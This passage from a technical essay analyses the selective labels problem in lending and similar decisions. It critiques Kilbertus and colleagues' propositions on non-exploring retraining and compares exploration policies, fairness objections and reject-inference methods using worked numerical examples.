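The table also shows that the proposition does not rule out learning the optimal rule, which is one of the tied maximisers because it makes the right decision about every kind of applicant in the data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove only that training on the induced distribution can produce a suboptimal rule, although they introduce the result as showing that it "leads to a suboptimal deterministic threshold rule". Which of the tied rules a lender gets depends on how its learning algorithm handles records unlike any in its training data, which the proposition does not cover.

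The stated condition is also flawed. If π₀ refused everyone in V, then V has no labelled cases, so P₀(y = 1 | V) is undefined and cannot be below c. If π₀ accepted part of V, the third step is false. The second step fails when V mixes good and bad risks. For example, bands A and C together repay 79% of the time, but the optimal rule refuses band C. If a group repays at a rate of exactly c, refusing it loses no utility, so the strict inequality in the conclusion fails.

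Defining V as the set of applicants who repay at a rate above c and whom π₀ refuses fixes all of these problems. If that set has positive probability and the model class is flexible enough, the rest of the proof works. If the starting threshold is at or below the best cut-off and repayment rises with the score, V is empty and the threshold is harmless, because the labels cover everyone worth accepting. The lender does not need labels for people who would lose it money. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore go too far when they remark that it does not matter how low the lender sets its initial threshold, because any threshold refuses somebody.

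### Proposition 2: retraining that never reopens a refusal

Lenders do not train once. They deploy a policy, collect labels for a while, update it and repeat. Write π_t for the policy after t updates. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update *non-exploring* if nobody whom the old policy refused would be accepted by the new one. The refused set can then only stay the same or grow:

W₀(π_t) ⊆ W₀(π_{t+1})

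The inclusion printed in the paper is reversed and would describe a policy that only becomes more lenient, but the definition in words makes the intended meaning clear.

Proposition 2 starts from a policy π₀ that is stricter than the optimal policy π*: it refuses everyone whom π* refuses, and some others as well. Suppose that update t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δ_t. Then, after T updates,

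Pr[π_T ≠ π*] ≥ 1 − (δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_T)

The cleanest proof takes three steps:

1. The probability that at least one update accepts a previously refused applicant is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Probability theorists call this the union bound.
2. If no update does so, the refused set never shrinks. After T updates it still contains everyone whom π₀ refused, including some people worth accepting.
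3. The policy π_T then differs from π*.

The published proof works backwards one update at a time, bounding the chance of having the optimal policy π* after t updates by δ_t plus the chance of having had it one update earlier. Taken alone, that step can fail, because a policy that is too lenient can reach π* by tightening, which involves no exploration. But a lender that began too strict would have had to explore earlier to become too lenient, and the union bound accounts for that exploration. The paper's inequality is also strict, which cannot be right, because the probability would have to exceed 1 if every δ were zero.

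The bound weakens with every update. Suppose each monthly update has a 2% chance of accepting someone the lender previously refused. After 12 updates, the chance that the lender still has a suboptimal policy is at least 76%. After 50, the δs sum to 1, so the lower bound is 0 and excludes no probability. The proposition therefore matters only if real learning algorithms are almost always non-exploring.

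### Learning only from visible mistakes

Kilbertus and colleagues argue that many algorithms are non-exploring because they are *error-based*, meaning they change their decisions only when they have made errors on the training data. The perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, adjusts its weights only after it misclassifies an example. If a cautious lender's borrowers have all repaid, such an algorithm finds no errors and leaves the lending rule unchanged. The lender's mistake was turning away applicants who would have repaid, and those applicants are missing from the data.

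By Corollary 3, if a threshold policy π differs from π* and has Pr[π(x) ≠ y] = 0, an error-based algorithm will never move it to π*. This follows from setting δ_t = 0 for every t in Proposition 2.

The paper describes this probability as "under P", the distribution of all applicants. The corollary fails under that reading, because a policy with no errors on the whole population accepts exactly the people who would repay, and no policy can earn more. The statement makes sense under the induced distribution, where having no errors means that every accepted applicant repays. Every accepted record then has p(x) = 1, which is above c, so π* accepts it too. The policy is therefore stricter than π*, as Proposition 2 requires.

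Valdrighi and colleagues give a similar small example. Applicants have a single feature x, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%, and everyone would repay. The lender gives each applicant a score of θx, where θ lies between 0 and some limit B, and accepts anyone with a score of at least 0.

- With every label available, the log loss is smallest at θ = 0. Everybody scores 0 and gets a loan.
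- With any positive θ, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, the loss on them keeps falling as θ rises, and retraining pushes θ to B. The lender becomes more confident in a rule that refuses 90% of good payers.

The gap between the two solutions is the largest that the parameter range allows, even though the population never changes. But the example relies on a crude model. Without a constant term, a score of θx cannot give both kinds of applicant a high probability of repayment, so the model cannot represent the true probabilities.

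Perfect repayment is also rare. Band A repays 95% of its loans, so the chance that 100 such loans include no default is 0.6%. An error-based algorithm can learn from the defaults, but the only errors on record are loans that the lender should have refused, which are reasons to tighten the rule. The data can't show when to relax it, because they don't include refused applicants who would have repaid.

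Kilbertus and colleagues give gradient boosted trees, a popular method that adds many small decision trees together, as an example of error-based learning, but this seems doubtful. In the usual form of the method, each new tree fits the gap between the outcome and the predicted probability. If a borrower repays after a prediction of 0.9, the gap is 0.1, so the model changes even though the decision was correct. A model refitted from scratch on borrowers who all repaid would change more. Its data would contain only one outcome, so it would typically predict repayment for everyone, including the people the lender had been refusing.

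Corollary 3 thus describes a lender that amends an existing rule after visible mistakes. A lender that keeps a separate repayment rate for each band and refuses any band without a record also fits Proposition 2 exactly. If it starts by lending only to band A, it will never lend to band B, and it gives up 0.012 per applicant for as long as it operates.

### The credit-score simulation

Most lenders use a statistical model that gives an estimate for every possible record, including those it has no data on. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated such a lender with real credit scores.

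The data are a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, used in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The scores run from 300 to 850. A person counts as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. Because these figures do not depend on any one bank's decisions, the researchers could work out how the people refused by the simulated bank would have fared.

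The simulated bank has the scores but not the repayment rates that go with them, and its cost is 0.7, as in the three-band example. The simulation had four steps:

1. The bank picks a starting threshold between 500 and 800 and lends to everyone above it. For each threshold, the researchers drew 10,000 scores from a population of 80% white and 20% black applicants.
2. The bank fits a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve with an intercept and a slope, to the repayment data. L2 regularisation penalises large coefficients, and five-fold cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty: the bank fits the curve on four-fifths of the data, scores it on the rest, and rotates.
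3. The bank's new rule accepts everyone whose predicted probability of repayment exceeds 0.7.
4. The researchers estimate the utility of the new rule on one million cases from the whole population, together with the difference in acceptance rates between the two groups.

Starting thresholds of about 650 and above led to "essentially useless decisions". More lenient starting thresholds could produce nearly optimal utility, with smaller differences between the groups than under the highest-utility policy. The strict thresholds also equalised acceptance rates, but so does any rule that accepts everybody or nobody.

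A threshold of 650 is not extreme. Hardt and colleagues note that lenders commonly use 620 as the cut-off for prime-rate loans, and that 82% of people at that score do not default. A bank that needs only 70% of borrowers at its cut-off to repay should therefore set it somewhat below 620. If that bank had started at 650, it would have learned almost nothing useful about where to set its cut-off.

Kilbertus and colleagues chose the large sample to show that a shortage of data did not cause the failure. They attribute it to imperfect predictive models and add that more data collected under the same threshold would not fix it. A likely mechanism is that almost everyone with a high score repays, so the repayment curve is nearly flat where the bank has data. The slope is then hard to estimate, the penalty shrinks it further, and small errors in the slope become large errors in the predicted repayment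 rate a hundred points lower. More data would help if the true curve were exactly logistic, because a large enough sample from any range of scores would then determine its intercept and slope, and with them the repayment rate for every refused applicant.

The lenient thresholds succeeded for the same reason. The fitted curve can lower the cut-off as well as raise it, so Proposition 2, which covers only non-exploring updates, does not apply. When the bank began below the best cut-off, its data already covered everybody worth accepting, and when it began moderately above, it had to extrapolate only a short distance.

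The simulation is limited as evidence about real lending because it covers one feature, one kind of model and a single round of retraining. It also counts default on any account, while a bank cares about default on the new loan. For people with a score of 620, Hardt and colleagues put the chance of default at 18% on any account but about 2% on an individual new loan. A real bank would have a different cost and an even flatter curve to learn from. The failure above 650 is therefore best read as a demonstration that a routine procedure can go badly wrong, and the number 650 has no wider meaning.

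### When extrapolation succeeds

The propositions leave open when a lender that never explores will learn the right rule anyway. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, answer this for a broad range of bandit problems, in which a decision-maker chooses repeatedly and sees only the result of the action it took. The decision-maker knows a class of reward functions that contains the true one. The greedy algorithm fits a function from this class to all past results by least squares, takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and never explores.

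Their answer uses what they call a decoy, a reward function in the class whose best action is not truly the best, but which correctly predicts that action's reward. A decision-maker that comes to believe in the decoy takes this action, gets exactly the reward it expected, and has no reason to change its mind.

For the lender, the belief that band A repays 95% of the time, band B 60% and band C 40% is a decoy. Under this belief, the best rule is to accept band A and refuse the rest. The loans to band A then earn an average of 0.25 each and the refusals earn nothing, both as expected, so the lender never sees evidence that the figure for band B is false. If the lender knew that band B always repays 21 percentage points less often than band A, this belief would no longer be in the class, and the data on band A would be enough to determine band B's repayment rate.

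Slivkins and colleagues proved, for finite classes, that the presence or absence of a decoy decides the outcome:

- Without a decoy, the total loss from wrong decisions grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, whatever data the algorithm started with.
- With a decoy, and a single initial trial of each action, there is a positive probability that the algorithm takes the decoy's action forever. The expected loss then grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

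In lending, the probability of getting stuck need not be small, though it may be in theory. Suppose the lender makes some trial loans to band B, whose true repayment rate is 74%, and afterwards accepts the band only while its average repayment rate is at least 70%. The chance that the average is below 70% at the end of the trial is 26% after one loan, 25% after 10 and about 15% after 100. Lending to band B then stops, so the low average is never corrected. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because if the trial loans to band C happened to go well, the lender would keep lending and the defaults would soon bring the average down.

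When there is no decoy, any algorithm succeeds as long as it stops taking actions it has confidently identified as inferior. The greedy algorithm does no better than others in such cases. For decisions that depend on a record, as in lending, the greedy algorithm succeeds when rewards are a linear function of the features and the cases are diverse enough. When the only assumption is that similar cases have similar rewards, it fails for almost all problems. Slivkins and colleagues conclude informally that success appears to need both varied cases and a parametric model, one with a fixed set of parameters that links the rewards of different cases.

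These guarantees require the model class to contain the true model, which a lender can rarely be sure of. Kilbertus and colleagues ran two artificial experiments in which a logistic predictor did not meet this condition. In both, they retrained a threshold rule on newly accepted cases for 200 rounds.

- In one, the probability of a good outcome rose steadily with a score between −0.8 and 0.8, and the best cut-off was −0.3. Each round brought 32,768 new applicants, or more than six million in all. The predictor fitted the high scores well, received no data from the low ones, and never found the cut-off.
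- In the other, the probability rose above the cost, dipped below it and rose again, so there were two separate profitable ranges. The rule settled at a score of about 5 and received no data from scores below 4. It never discovered the profitable range on the far side of the dip.

Standard validation does not detect this problem. In the credit-score simulation, cross-validation compared penalties by how well each curve predicted repayment among accepted applicants, but the curves differ most in their predictions for rejected applicants. Suppose that band A covers scores from 700 to 800, and that repayment rises from 93% at the bottom to 97% at the top. A logistic curve through those two points predicts 89% at a score of 650 and 78% at 550. Suppose also that bands B and C lie around those scores. Their true repayment rates are 74% and 40%, and a lender that relied on the curve would accept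 everyone and earn 0.077 instead of 0.137. A more cautious model, whose estimates approach 50% further from the data, could fit band A just as well and lead the lender to refuse bands B and C.

Lenders can get a hint about whether the threshold is right from the borrowers closest to it. If repayment improves steadily with the score and these borrowers repay at about the rate c, the threshold is roughly right. If they repay 93% of the time when c is 70%, it is almost certainly too high. How far to lower it depends on how repayment varies with the score below the threshold, and the experiment with two profitable ranges shows that repayment may not improve steadily. Kilbertus gives an extreme case in which a racist policy has rejected every applicant from one group, so there are no data on that group and no guarantee of how a predictor will extrapolate to its members. Lenders can check an extrapolation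 directly by accepting some applicants whom the rule would refuse and seeing whether they repay.

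## Choosing which rejected cases to accept in order to learn

Kilbertus and colleagues call a policy *exploring* if it gives every kind of applicant in the population some chance of acceptance, including those below the lender's cut-off. Formally, π₀(x) must be above zero on every set of records that has positive probability among applicants. The chance may be small and may differ between kinds of applicant. With data from such a policy, the lender can estimate the utility of any other policy by inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to loans that were less likely to be made.

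The simplest exploring policy accepts each applicant on a coin flip. Its borrowers are a representative sample of all applicants, but half of band A would go without loans, and a court using it would release defendants at random. Kilbertus and colleagues reject it for such reasons and prove that it is unnecessary. Their Proposition 4 states that a lender with data from any exploring policy can identify policies whose utility is arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof uses a policy that accepts everyone worth accepting and a fraction 1/n of everyone else. For the three-band lender, this policy falls short of the maximum by 0.060/n, which is 0.012 when n is 5 and 0.0006 when n is 100.

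The proposition assumes unlimited data. A policy that lends to one band B applicant in a million is exploring by the definition, but a lender that used it would never collect enough band B labels to learn from. In hindsight, the requirement is also stricter than necessary, because labels from bands A and B alone would lead the lender to the best policy. But the lender can't know beforehand that it can leave out band C.

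### What the labels cost

Suppose the lender currently accepts only band A, which earns 0.125 per applicant, and starts accepting applicants from bands B and C with probability 0.2. Band B then adds 0.2 × 0.012 = 0.0024 per applicant and band C subtracts 0.2 × 0.060 = 0.012, a net cost of 0.0096. If the lender knew in advance to explore only band B, its profit would rise by 0.0024 per applicant from the first day.

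About 3,000 of 10,000 applicants are in band B, so the lender makes about 600 loans to the band. If 74% of borrowers in the band repay, the standard error over 600 loans is 1.8 percentage points, which puts the rate about 2.2 standard errors above the break-even rate of 70%. The chance that fewer than 70% of these loans are repaid, and that the lender therefore refuses the band for good, is a little over 1%. The trial costs 96 units. Accepting band B afterwards earns an extra 0.012 units per applicant, so the lender recovers the cost after 8,000 later applicants.

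Most of the trial's cost is avoidable. The 400 loans to band C lose 120 units, while the 600 loans to band B earn 24. Band C repays so rarely that about 25 loans are enough to put its repayment rate three standard errors below the cost. A lender that stopped lending to band C at that point would lose 7.5 units on it, and the whole trial would make a profit.

The payback also depends on band B's repayment rate. If it were 60%, the full trial would cost 180 units and only confirm that the old rule was right. A lender that thought 74% and 60% equally likely would need about 23,000 later applicants, rather than 8,000, to recover the cost of the trial on average.

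Lowering the acceptance probability does not make the labels cheaper. At 0.02, the lender would still pay 96 units for 600 labels from band B, but it would need 100,000 applicants to get them and would refuse nearly all of band B in the meantime. It would lose about 1,300 units relative to the best policy before it learned the answer, compared with 216 at 0.2. The reason to explore slowly is that outcomes take time to arrive. If defaults take a year to show, a lender that explores quickly will have made hundreds of loans to band C before it learns anything from the first.

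Exploration can cost far less than in this example. In the simulated debt-collection benchmark *JUBILEE* (2026), raising the exploration share from zero to 8% lowered the existing policy's expected score by US$1.66 per decision in one simulated world and US$1.41 in another, or about 0.5%. Each comparison used 20 simulated populations of a million borrowers. The same 8% would cost the three-band lender about 3% of its profit, because many of its exploratory loans would go to band C. The benchmark's score is not the cash a collector finally recovers, and *JUBILEE* did not evaluate how exploration affects that cash.

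Kilbertus and colleagues compared exploring policies with threshold rules on COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, which record whether defendants were rearrested within two years. They tracked effective utility, the average utility of the decisions made during learning, including losses from exploration. Threshold rules did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies were ahead after 100 of the 200 rounds. The exploring policies were trained for utility and the threshold rules for predictive accuracy, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from exploration.

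### Who gets the chance

Policies that explore differ mainly in how they distribute the chances of acceptance among applicants. The table compares several for the three-band lender, assuming its model gives bands A, B and C scores of 2, −1 and −2. A positive score means the applicant looks worth accepting.

| Policy | Chance of a loan in A, B and C | Utility | Loans to B per 10,000 applicants | Loans to C per 10,000 applicants |
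|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip for everyone | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.039 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Fixed 20% below the cut-off | 100%, 20%, 20% | 0.115 | 600 | 400 |
| Logistic | 88%, 27%, 12% | 0.106 | 807 | 238 |
| Semi-logistic | 100%, 27%, 12% | 0.121 | 807 | 238 |
| Floor between B and C, 20% above it | 100%, 20%, 0% | 0.127 | 600 | 0 |

The logistic policy of Kilbertus and colleagues accepts an applicant with score s with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This probability is always strictly between 0 and 1, so every logistic policy is exploring. It is also smooth in the score, which makes the policy easy to train by gradient ascent. Among applicants below the cut-off, those just under it are the most likely to be accepted, and they are also the most likely to be wrongly refused. The probability falls quickly at lower scores. An applicant with a score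 of −10 has one chance in 22,000 of being accepted, so in practice the policy hardly explores the bottom of the range.

The logistic policy also refuses 12% of band A. These refusals cost 0.015 per applicant, more than twice the loss from its loans to band C, and the lender learns nothing from them. Kilbertus and colleagues note that such refusals look wasteful to the bank and that applicants could contest them. Their semi-logistic policy therefore accepts everyone with a score of zero or more and uses the logistic probabilities only for lower scores. Under selective labels, the logistic version seems to have no advantage except the convenience of a single smooth formula.

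Accepting everyone below the cut-off with the same small probability is the simplest design to explain and audit. It is also the best protection against a model that is badly wrong about people with low scores. In the artificial experiment with two profitable ranges, this design would eventually have produced labels in the range that the threshold rule missed. The drawback is that the lender accepts its worst applicants at the same rate as borderline ones.

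### A floor under the exploration

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, limit that price by exploring only down to a floor. They assume that the firm knows the general shape of the score distribution among people who would default, such as a bell curve, but has one parameter wrong, such as its position. The firm then repeats four steps:

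1. It calculates the best cut-off from its current estimates.
2. It picks a reference score, for example the estimated median among people who would default. It sets the floor so that it expects equal numbers of them between the floor and the reference and between the reference and the cut-off.
3. It accepts everybody above the cut-off, accepts people between the floor and the cut-off with a small probability, and refuses everyone else.
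4. It moves the reference to the median score of the defaulters it actually observed in that range, and updates the distribution to match.

If the estimate is right, the observed defaulters split evenly around the reference, which does not move. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth when the distributions have a single peak. A firm that never explores overestimates the scores of both repayers and defaulters, so it sets its cut-off too high. The estimates also converge if the firm explores without a floor.

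In their simulations, exploring without a floor corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions overall. But exploring with a floor did better when they weighted each mistake exponentially by the person's distance from the cut-off. The floor is therefore worth having if a loan to somebody far below the cut-off loses much more than a loan to a borderline applicant. This is true of the three-band lender, which loses 0.30 on a loan to band C, though an exponential weight is a strong assumption.

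The floor works because the firm can use the assumed shape to estimate outcomes it never observes. A policy with a floor does not explore in the sense of Kilbertus and colleagues, and it could miss a profitable group of applicants below the floor for as long as it runs.

### Small loans as trials

A lender can also make each trial cheaper. Yang and colleagues suggest offering a small loan before a large one, or an internship before a job. They assume that everybody who would repay the large loan also repays the small one, and that a fraction γ of those who would default on the large loan repay the small one. Under these assumptions, anyone who defaults on the small loan would also default on the large one, but someone who repays the small loan may still default on the large one.

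If γ is one half, band B repays 87% of its small loans and band C repays 70%. A lender that treated these as the repayment rates for full loans would wrongly conclude that band C breaks even. To correct them, the lender needs to estimate γ, which it can do only by making both small and full loans to similar people. Even when γ is known, the four-point gap between band B's repayment rate and the break-even rate shrinks to two points with small loans, so the lender needs about 1,130 of them to establish the gap at two standard errors, compared with about 480 full loans.

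Yang and colleagues prove, for bell-shaped distributions, that full-sized trials bring the next cut-off closer to the best one on average. They also give a condition under which small trials have a lower total cost. When full-sized trials lose money on average, this condition requires more applicants during the trial than after it, although trials are usually run because more applicants will come later. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and small trials still had the lower total cost in their experiments on income and credit-score data, with 500 people in each stage. Full-sized trials should compare better when many more applicants will follow.

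### Exploration that grows stricter

None of these designs includes a rule for when to stop. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) solves that problem for a single group of people who look alike, such as band B on its own. The lender knows only how many loans it has made to the group and what share were repaid. Each further loan brings a profit or loss and adds to this knowledge. A refusal does neither, so a lender that has reason to refuse one applicant has the same reason to refuse every later one, and it only has to decide when to stop lending.

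Suppose a lender has made three loans to a group, two of which were repaid. Each loan costs 0.7 and returns 1 if repaid, and profit on each applicant counts for 1% less than profit on the one before. The estimated repayment rate is 67%, so the next loan loses 0.033 on average. But if that borrower repays, the estimate rises to 75%, and lending to the group from then on is worth about 5 units. A two-in-three chance of gaining 5 units is worth 3.3, a hundred times the expected loss. If the lender had instead made 3,000 loans and seen 2,000 repaid, it should stop lending to the group, because one more repayment would barely change the estimate.

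Wei proved that this pattern holds generally when later profit counts for less. The best policy accepts everybody in the group while the estimated rate is above a cut-off, which starts below c and rises towards it as labels accumulate. The policy uses no randomness, which contradicts the suggestion that a lender must always give every kind of applicant a random chance of acceptance. The lender can still abandon a good group after a run of bad luck, because it then expects further loans to cost more than they would bring in.

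If the lender instead cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, every optimal policy keeps accepting applicants with positive probability, whatever the record so far, because any finite loss from learning disappears in an infinite average. This supports exploration in principle but doesn't show how much to explore, since accepting everyone forever also meets the condition.

A lender that sorts applicants into a few distinct bands could run Wei's rule separately for each band. With continuous features, hardly any two applicants are alike, so the number of loans to a group has no obvious meaning. Wei suggests using a measure of the model's confidence instead, but leaves the details to future work.

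### Choosing which claims to investigate

An insurer with a fixed number of investigators faces a harder choice, because each claim it investigates in order to learn takes the place of a more suspicious one. Revelas and colleagues propose selecting claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, so that the most suspicious claims are the most likely to be investigated but less suspicious ones sometimes are too.

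Revelas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated claims with two features between 0 and 1, both of which raised the probability of fraud equally. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, the usual strategy of picking the most suspicious claim always chose one with both features at 1. The model could learn the sum of the two effects from these claims but not the size of each, so it settled on wrong values. Random selection produced varied claims, and the model recovered both effects. Revelas and colleagues conjecture a general condition for this kind of success but have not proved it.

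However, the usual strategy lost no money in this simulation. The insurer's model was wrong, but it still picked out the claims most likely to be fraudulent, which were those with both features at 1. A wrong model does harm when it changes which claims the insurer investigates, for example if a new type of fraud appears among claims with other feature values.

Random selection can also reduce the number of frauds found. If one of ten claims has a 30% chance of fraud and the other nine each have a 5% chance, selecting in proportion to these chances picks the most suspicious claim only 40% of the time. The expected number of frauds found per investigation is then 0.15, compared with 0.30 if the insurer always picks that claim. When fraud is rare and most claims look harmless, an insurer would probably want to select a small share of its investigations at random and use the rest on the most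 suspicious claims.

Revelas and colleagues also compared their method with Thompson sampling, a standard approach. Thompson sampling keeps a separate range of plausible fraud rates for each group of claims, draws a rate at random from each range and investigates the group with the highest draw. It was slow to learn the rates of low-fraud groups. It had to learn 50 groups separately, while their method used a single formula that happened to be correct. Accurate rates for low-fraud groups are also less useful to an insurer that wants to catch fraud.

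### Collecting data to answer a known question

Sometimes the decision-maker already knows which new policy it wants to evaluate. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied how to choose the logging policy, which collects the data, so as to minimise the error of the later estimate. Their running example is a streaming service that recommends one item at a time.

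Choosing actions uniformly at random is the best way to limit the worst-case error only if the designer knows nothing about either the new policy or the chances of success. If both are known, the probability of each action should be proportional to the new policy's probability of taking it, multiplied by the square root of its chance of success. Suppose users play one item 90% of the time when it is recommended, and another 10% of the time. To evaluate a policy that recommends the more popular item 90% of the time, the service should recommend that item 96% of the time. To evaluate a policy that recommends it 10% of the time, the service should recommend it 25% of the time.

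In a simulation with 10,000 items, where the new policy chose among the ten best, 1,000 records collected by recommending the ten items that looked best were as informative as 100,000 records collected by recommending items uniformly at random.

When the new policy involves no randomness, the best way to evaluate it is to run it. A lender deciding only whether to add band B should therefore lend to everyone in bands A and B and nobody in band C, and would earn money while finding out. The data would be useless for deciding later whether to add band C. The square-root formula applies to rewards of 0 or 1, so a lender would have to adapt it to loans that can lose money.

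### What randomness buys in theory

Computer scientists study a simplified version of the lender's problem called *apple tasting*, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in 2000. A learner sees one apple after another and must taste or discard each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

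*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes the original result. If a rule that learns from full feedback makes at most M₊ mistakes of tasting bad apples and M₋ mistakes of discarding good ones, a randomised learner can handle T apples with at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) expected mistakes. The second term comes from tasting a random share q of the apples that the rule would discard. The learner tastes up to qT bad apples this way and discards about 1/q good ones for each error it has to discover, so the extra mistakes total up to about qT + M₋/q. This sum is smallest at q = √(M₋/T). With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples that the rule would discard, and it makes up to about 400 extra mistakes.

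Raman and colleagues showed that, when the labels have no noise, the number of mistakes a learner must make stays constant, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T, depending on the class of possible rules. Learning takes fewer mistakes when most cases are good than when good cases are rare. If exactly one unknown kind of apple is bad, the learner can taste everything and find it after one mistake. If exactly one unknown kind is good, the learner has to search for it, and its mistakes grow with T.

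Randomness matters less than these methods suggest. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proved that a learner without randomness can learn every class that a randomised one can, and that without noise it makes at most about √(log T) times as many mistakes over T cases. The gap is much wider with noise. If even the best rule makes about √T mistakes, the randomised learner's mistakes grow roughly like √T and the deterministic learner's like T^(3/4). For a million cases, ignoring constants, that is a few thousand mistakes against more than 30,000.

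These bounds assume that an adversary chooses the cases. It can predict when a deterministic learner will accept a case and send a bad one at that moment. Most loan applicants don't behave like this, so a lender has less to gain from randomness than the theory implies. But people who commit insurance fraud may well learn which claims an insurer never checks.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner chooses the order in which it considers the cases, as a company does when it picks candidates to interview from a pile of applications. As the number of cases grows, the number of mistakes then follows one of four patterns: it stays constant, grows at most logarithmically, grows roughly like the square root of the number of cases, or grows in proportion to it. In most settings, deterministic strategies do about as well as random ones.

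### Whether a lottery is fair to the people in it

The main objection to exploration is that two people with identical records can receive different decisions on a matter as serious as bail or credit. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that society may find some exploring policies unacceptable, and say that criminal justice needs a wider discussion of non-deterministic decisions.

One reply is that the applicants given a small chance of acceptance would otherwise certainly be refused. Under the semi-logistic policy, a lender with enough money to lend still accepts everyone its threshold rule would have accepted, so the random acceptances are all additional. People whom a prejudiced past policy always refused have the most to gain. In the COMPAS experiment, the exploring policies also had smaller differences in acceptance rates between groups than the threshold rules.

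This reply assumes that acceptance is a benefit. In the lending trial, about 240 of the 400 borrowers from band C would default, as would about 156 of the 600 from band B, and a default can damage a person's credit record for years. Part of the harm from the lender's learning would therefore fall on its customers. A floor, a small first loan, or stopping the loans to band C after the first 25 would reduce that harm. In bail, the harm of a mistaken release falls on potential victims, who have no part in the decision, so the argument that the lottery only adds opportunities is much weaker.

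Another reply is to avoid randomness. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that a rule such as accepting every n-th case can also satisfy the definition of an exploring policy. A lender could accept every fifth applicant from band B, and an auditor could check that it had done so. An applicant's place in the count has to be unrelated to their prospects of repaying. If people could learn their place in the queue, some would time their applications, and the fifth applicant would no longer be typical. The fourth applicant's outcome would also still depend on something unrelated to their record.

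Wei's policy treats everybody in a group alike at any one time, which answers the complaint about identical records. But it is more lenient with people who apply early, while the lender is still unsure about the group, than with later applicants. Wei calls this "sequence unfairness". This difference in treatment may be easier to defend than a lottery, because the lender can point to the evidence that changed its mind, although a refused applicant could fairly reply that the evidence concerns other people.

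## Learning when no rejected case may be accepted

Some decision-makers cannot use any of these exploration designs. A court may refuse to release defendants at random, and a bank's risk rules may forbid loans that it predicts will lose money. Such a bank still has the applications it rejected, but it must make assumptions about how those loans would have turned out. The available methods differ in how much they assume and in whether anyone can check those assumptions.

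### Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants

Credit analysts call this guesswork reject inference. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that they still disagree about whether it works. Some attribute any gain to chance, while others expect moderate improvements.

The simplest method fits a model to the accepted applicants, predicts a repayment probability for each refused applicant, and refits the model to both groups, treating the predictions as outcomes. For a logistic regression without a penalty, this changes nothing, because the added cases already lie exactly on the fitted curve. Rounding each prediction to "repaid" or "defaulted" moves the curve, but adds no information about whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

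Another common method, augmentation, gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. It assumes that accepted and refused applicants with similar records repay equally often. This assumption fails when the loan officer interviews band B and lends to the more convincing half. That half repays 85% of the time and the whole band 74%, so the refused half must repay 63% of the time, but augmentation would assign them 85%. The lender would expect to earn 0.15 on each loan to the refused half but would lose 0.07. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, describe this as a missing-variable problem, because something absent from the records, here the officer's impression, affects both acceptance and repayment.

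According to *Reject inference in survival analysis by augmentation* (2017), the earlier literature suggests that augmentation does not appreciably improve logistic and probit models. It does not help them rank applicants better, and it makes the right cut-off harder to find.

Newer methods guess labels for fewer refused applicants. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) screens out those who look unlike the accepted applicants and labels only those for whom the model is confident. This avoids the most extreme extrapolations, but it probably also leaves out the people about whom the lender knows least. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) also labels only some refused applicants. In simulations where acceptance depended only on recorded features, its method recovered more than 22% of the performance lost by training on accepted applicants alone. The paper also used data from a real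 trial in which a lender had accepted applicants at random, and concluded that reject inference has only modest potential. It found more promise in correcting the evaluation of a scorecard for bias, which raised profit by about 8% when used to choose the acceptance rate.

### Accuracy can rise while the rule gets worse

A lender that retrains repeatedly can mistake a change in its data for an improvement in its model. Suppose the model predicts that everybody will repay. It is correct for 77.7% of all applicants, but if the lender has accepted only band A, it is correct for 95% of the recorded outcomes. Its recall, the share of defaulters it identifies, is zero in both cases. A lender that tracks only accuracy won't notice when recall falls.

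Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, found this pattern when they tested several reject inference methods over a cycle of retraining, using three real loan datasets and two machine learning methods. Accuracy improved while recall collapsed, so the models seemed to be getting better as they became worse at screening out defaulters. Their remedy is to approve 2–5% of refused applicants, which this lender may not do. Judging that remedy by accuracy would also have been misleading, since accuracy was highest when no refused applicants were approved.

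*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025), written a year earlier by the same two researchers, describes a different illusion, in which accuracy fell slightly over retraining while recall improved. A lender therefore can't just switch from accuracy to recall, because either can mislead when the labels come only from accepted cases.

### What the German bank's data can identify

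Statisticians have a more principled correction for cases where acceptance depends on the outcome itself. It requires a shadow variable, a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but does not affect acceptance among people with the same outcome and otherwise identical records.

Suppose half of band B's applicants have a savings account, and the loan officer doesn't know which ones. The lender observes the following:

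| Band B applicants | Accepted and repaid | Accepted and defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a savings account | 50.4% | 3.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a savings account | 38.4% | 7.2% | 54.4% |

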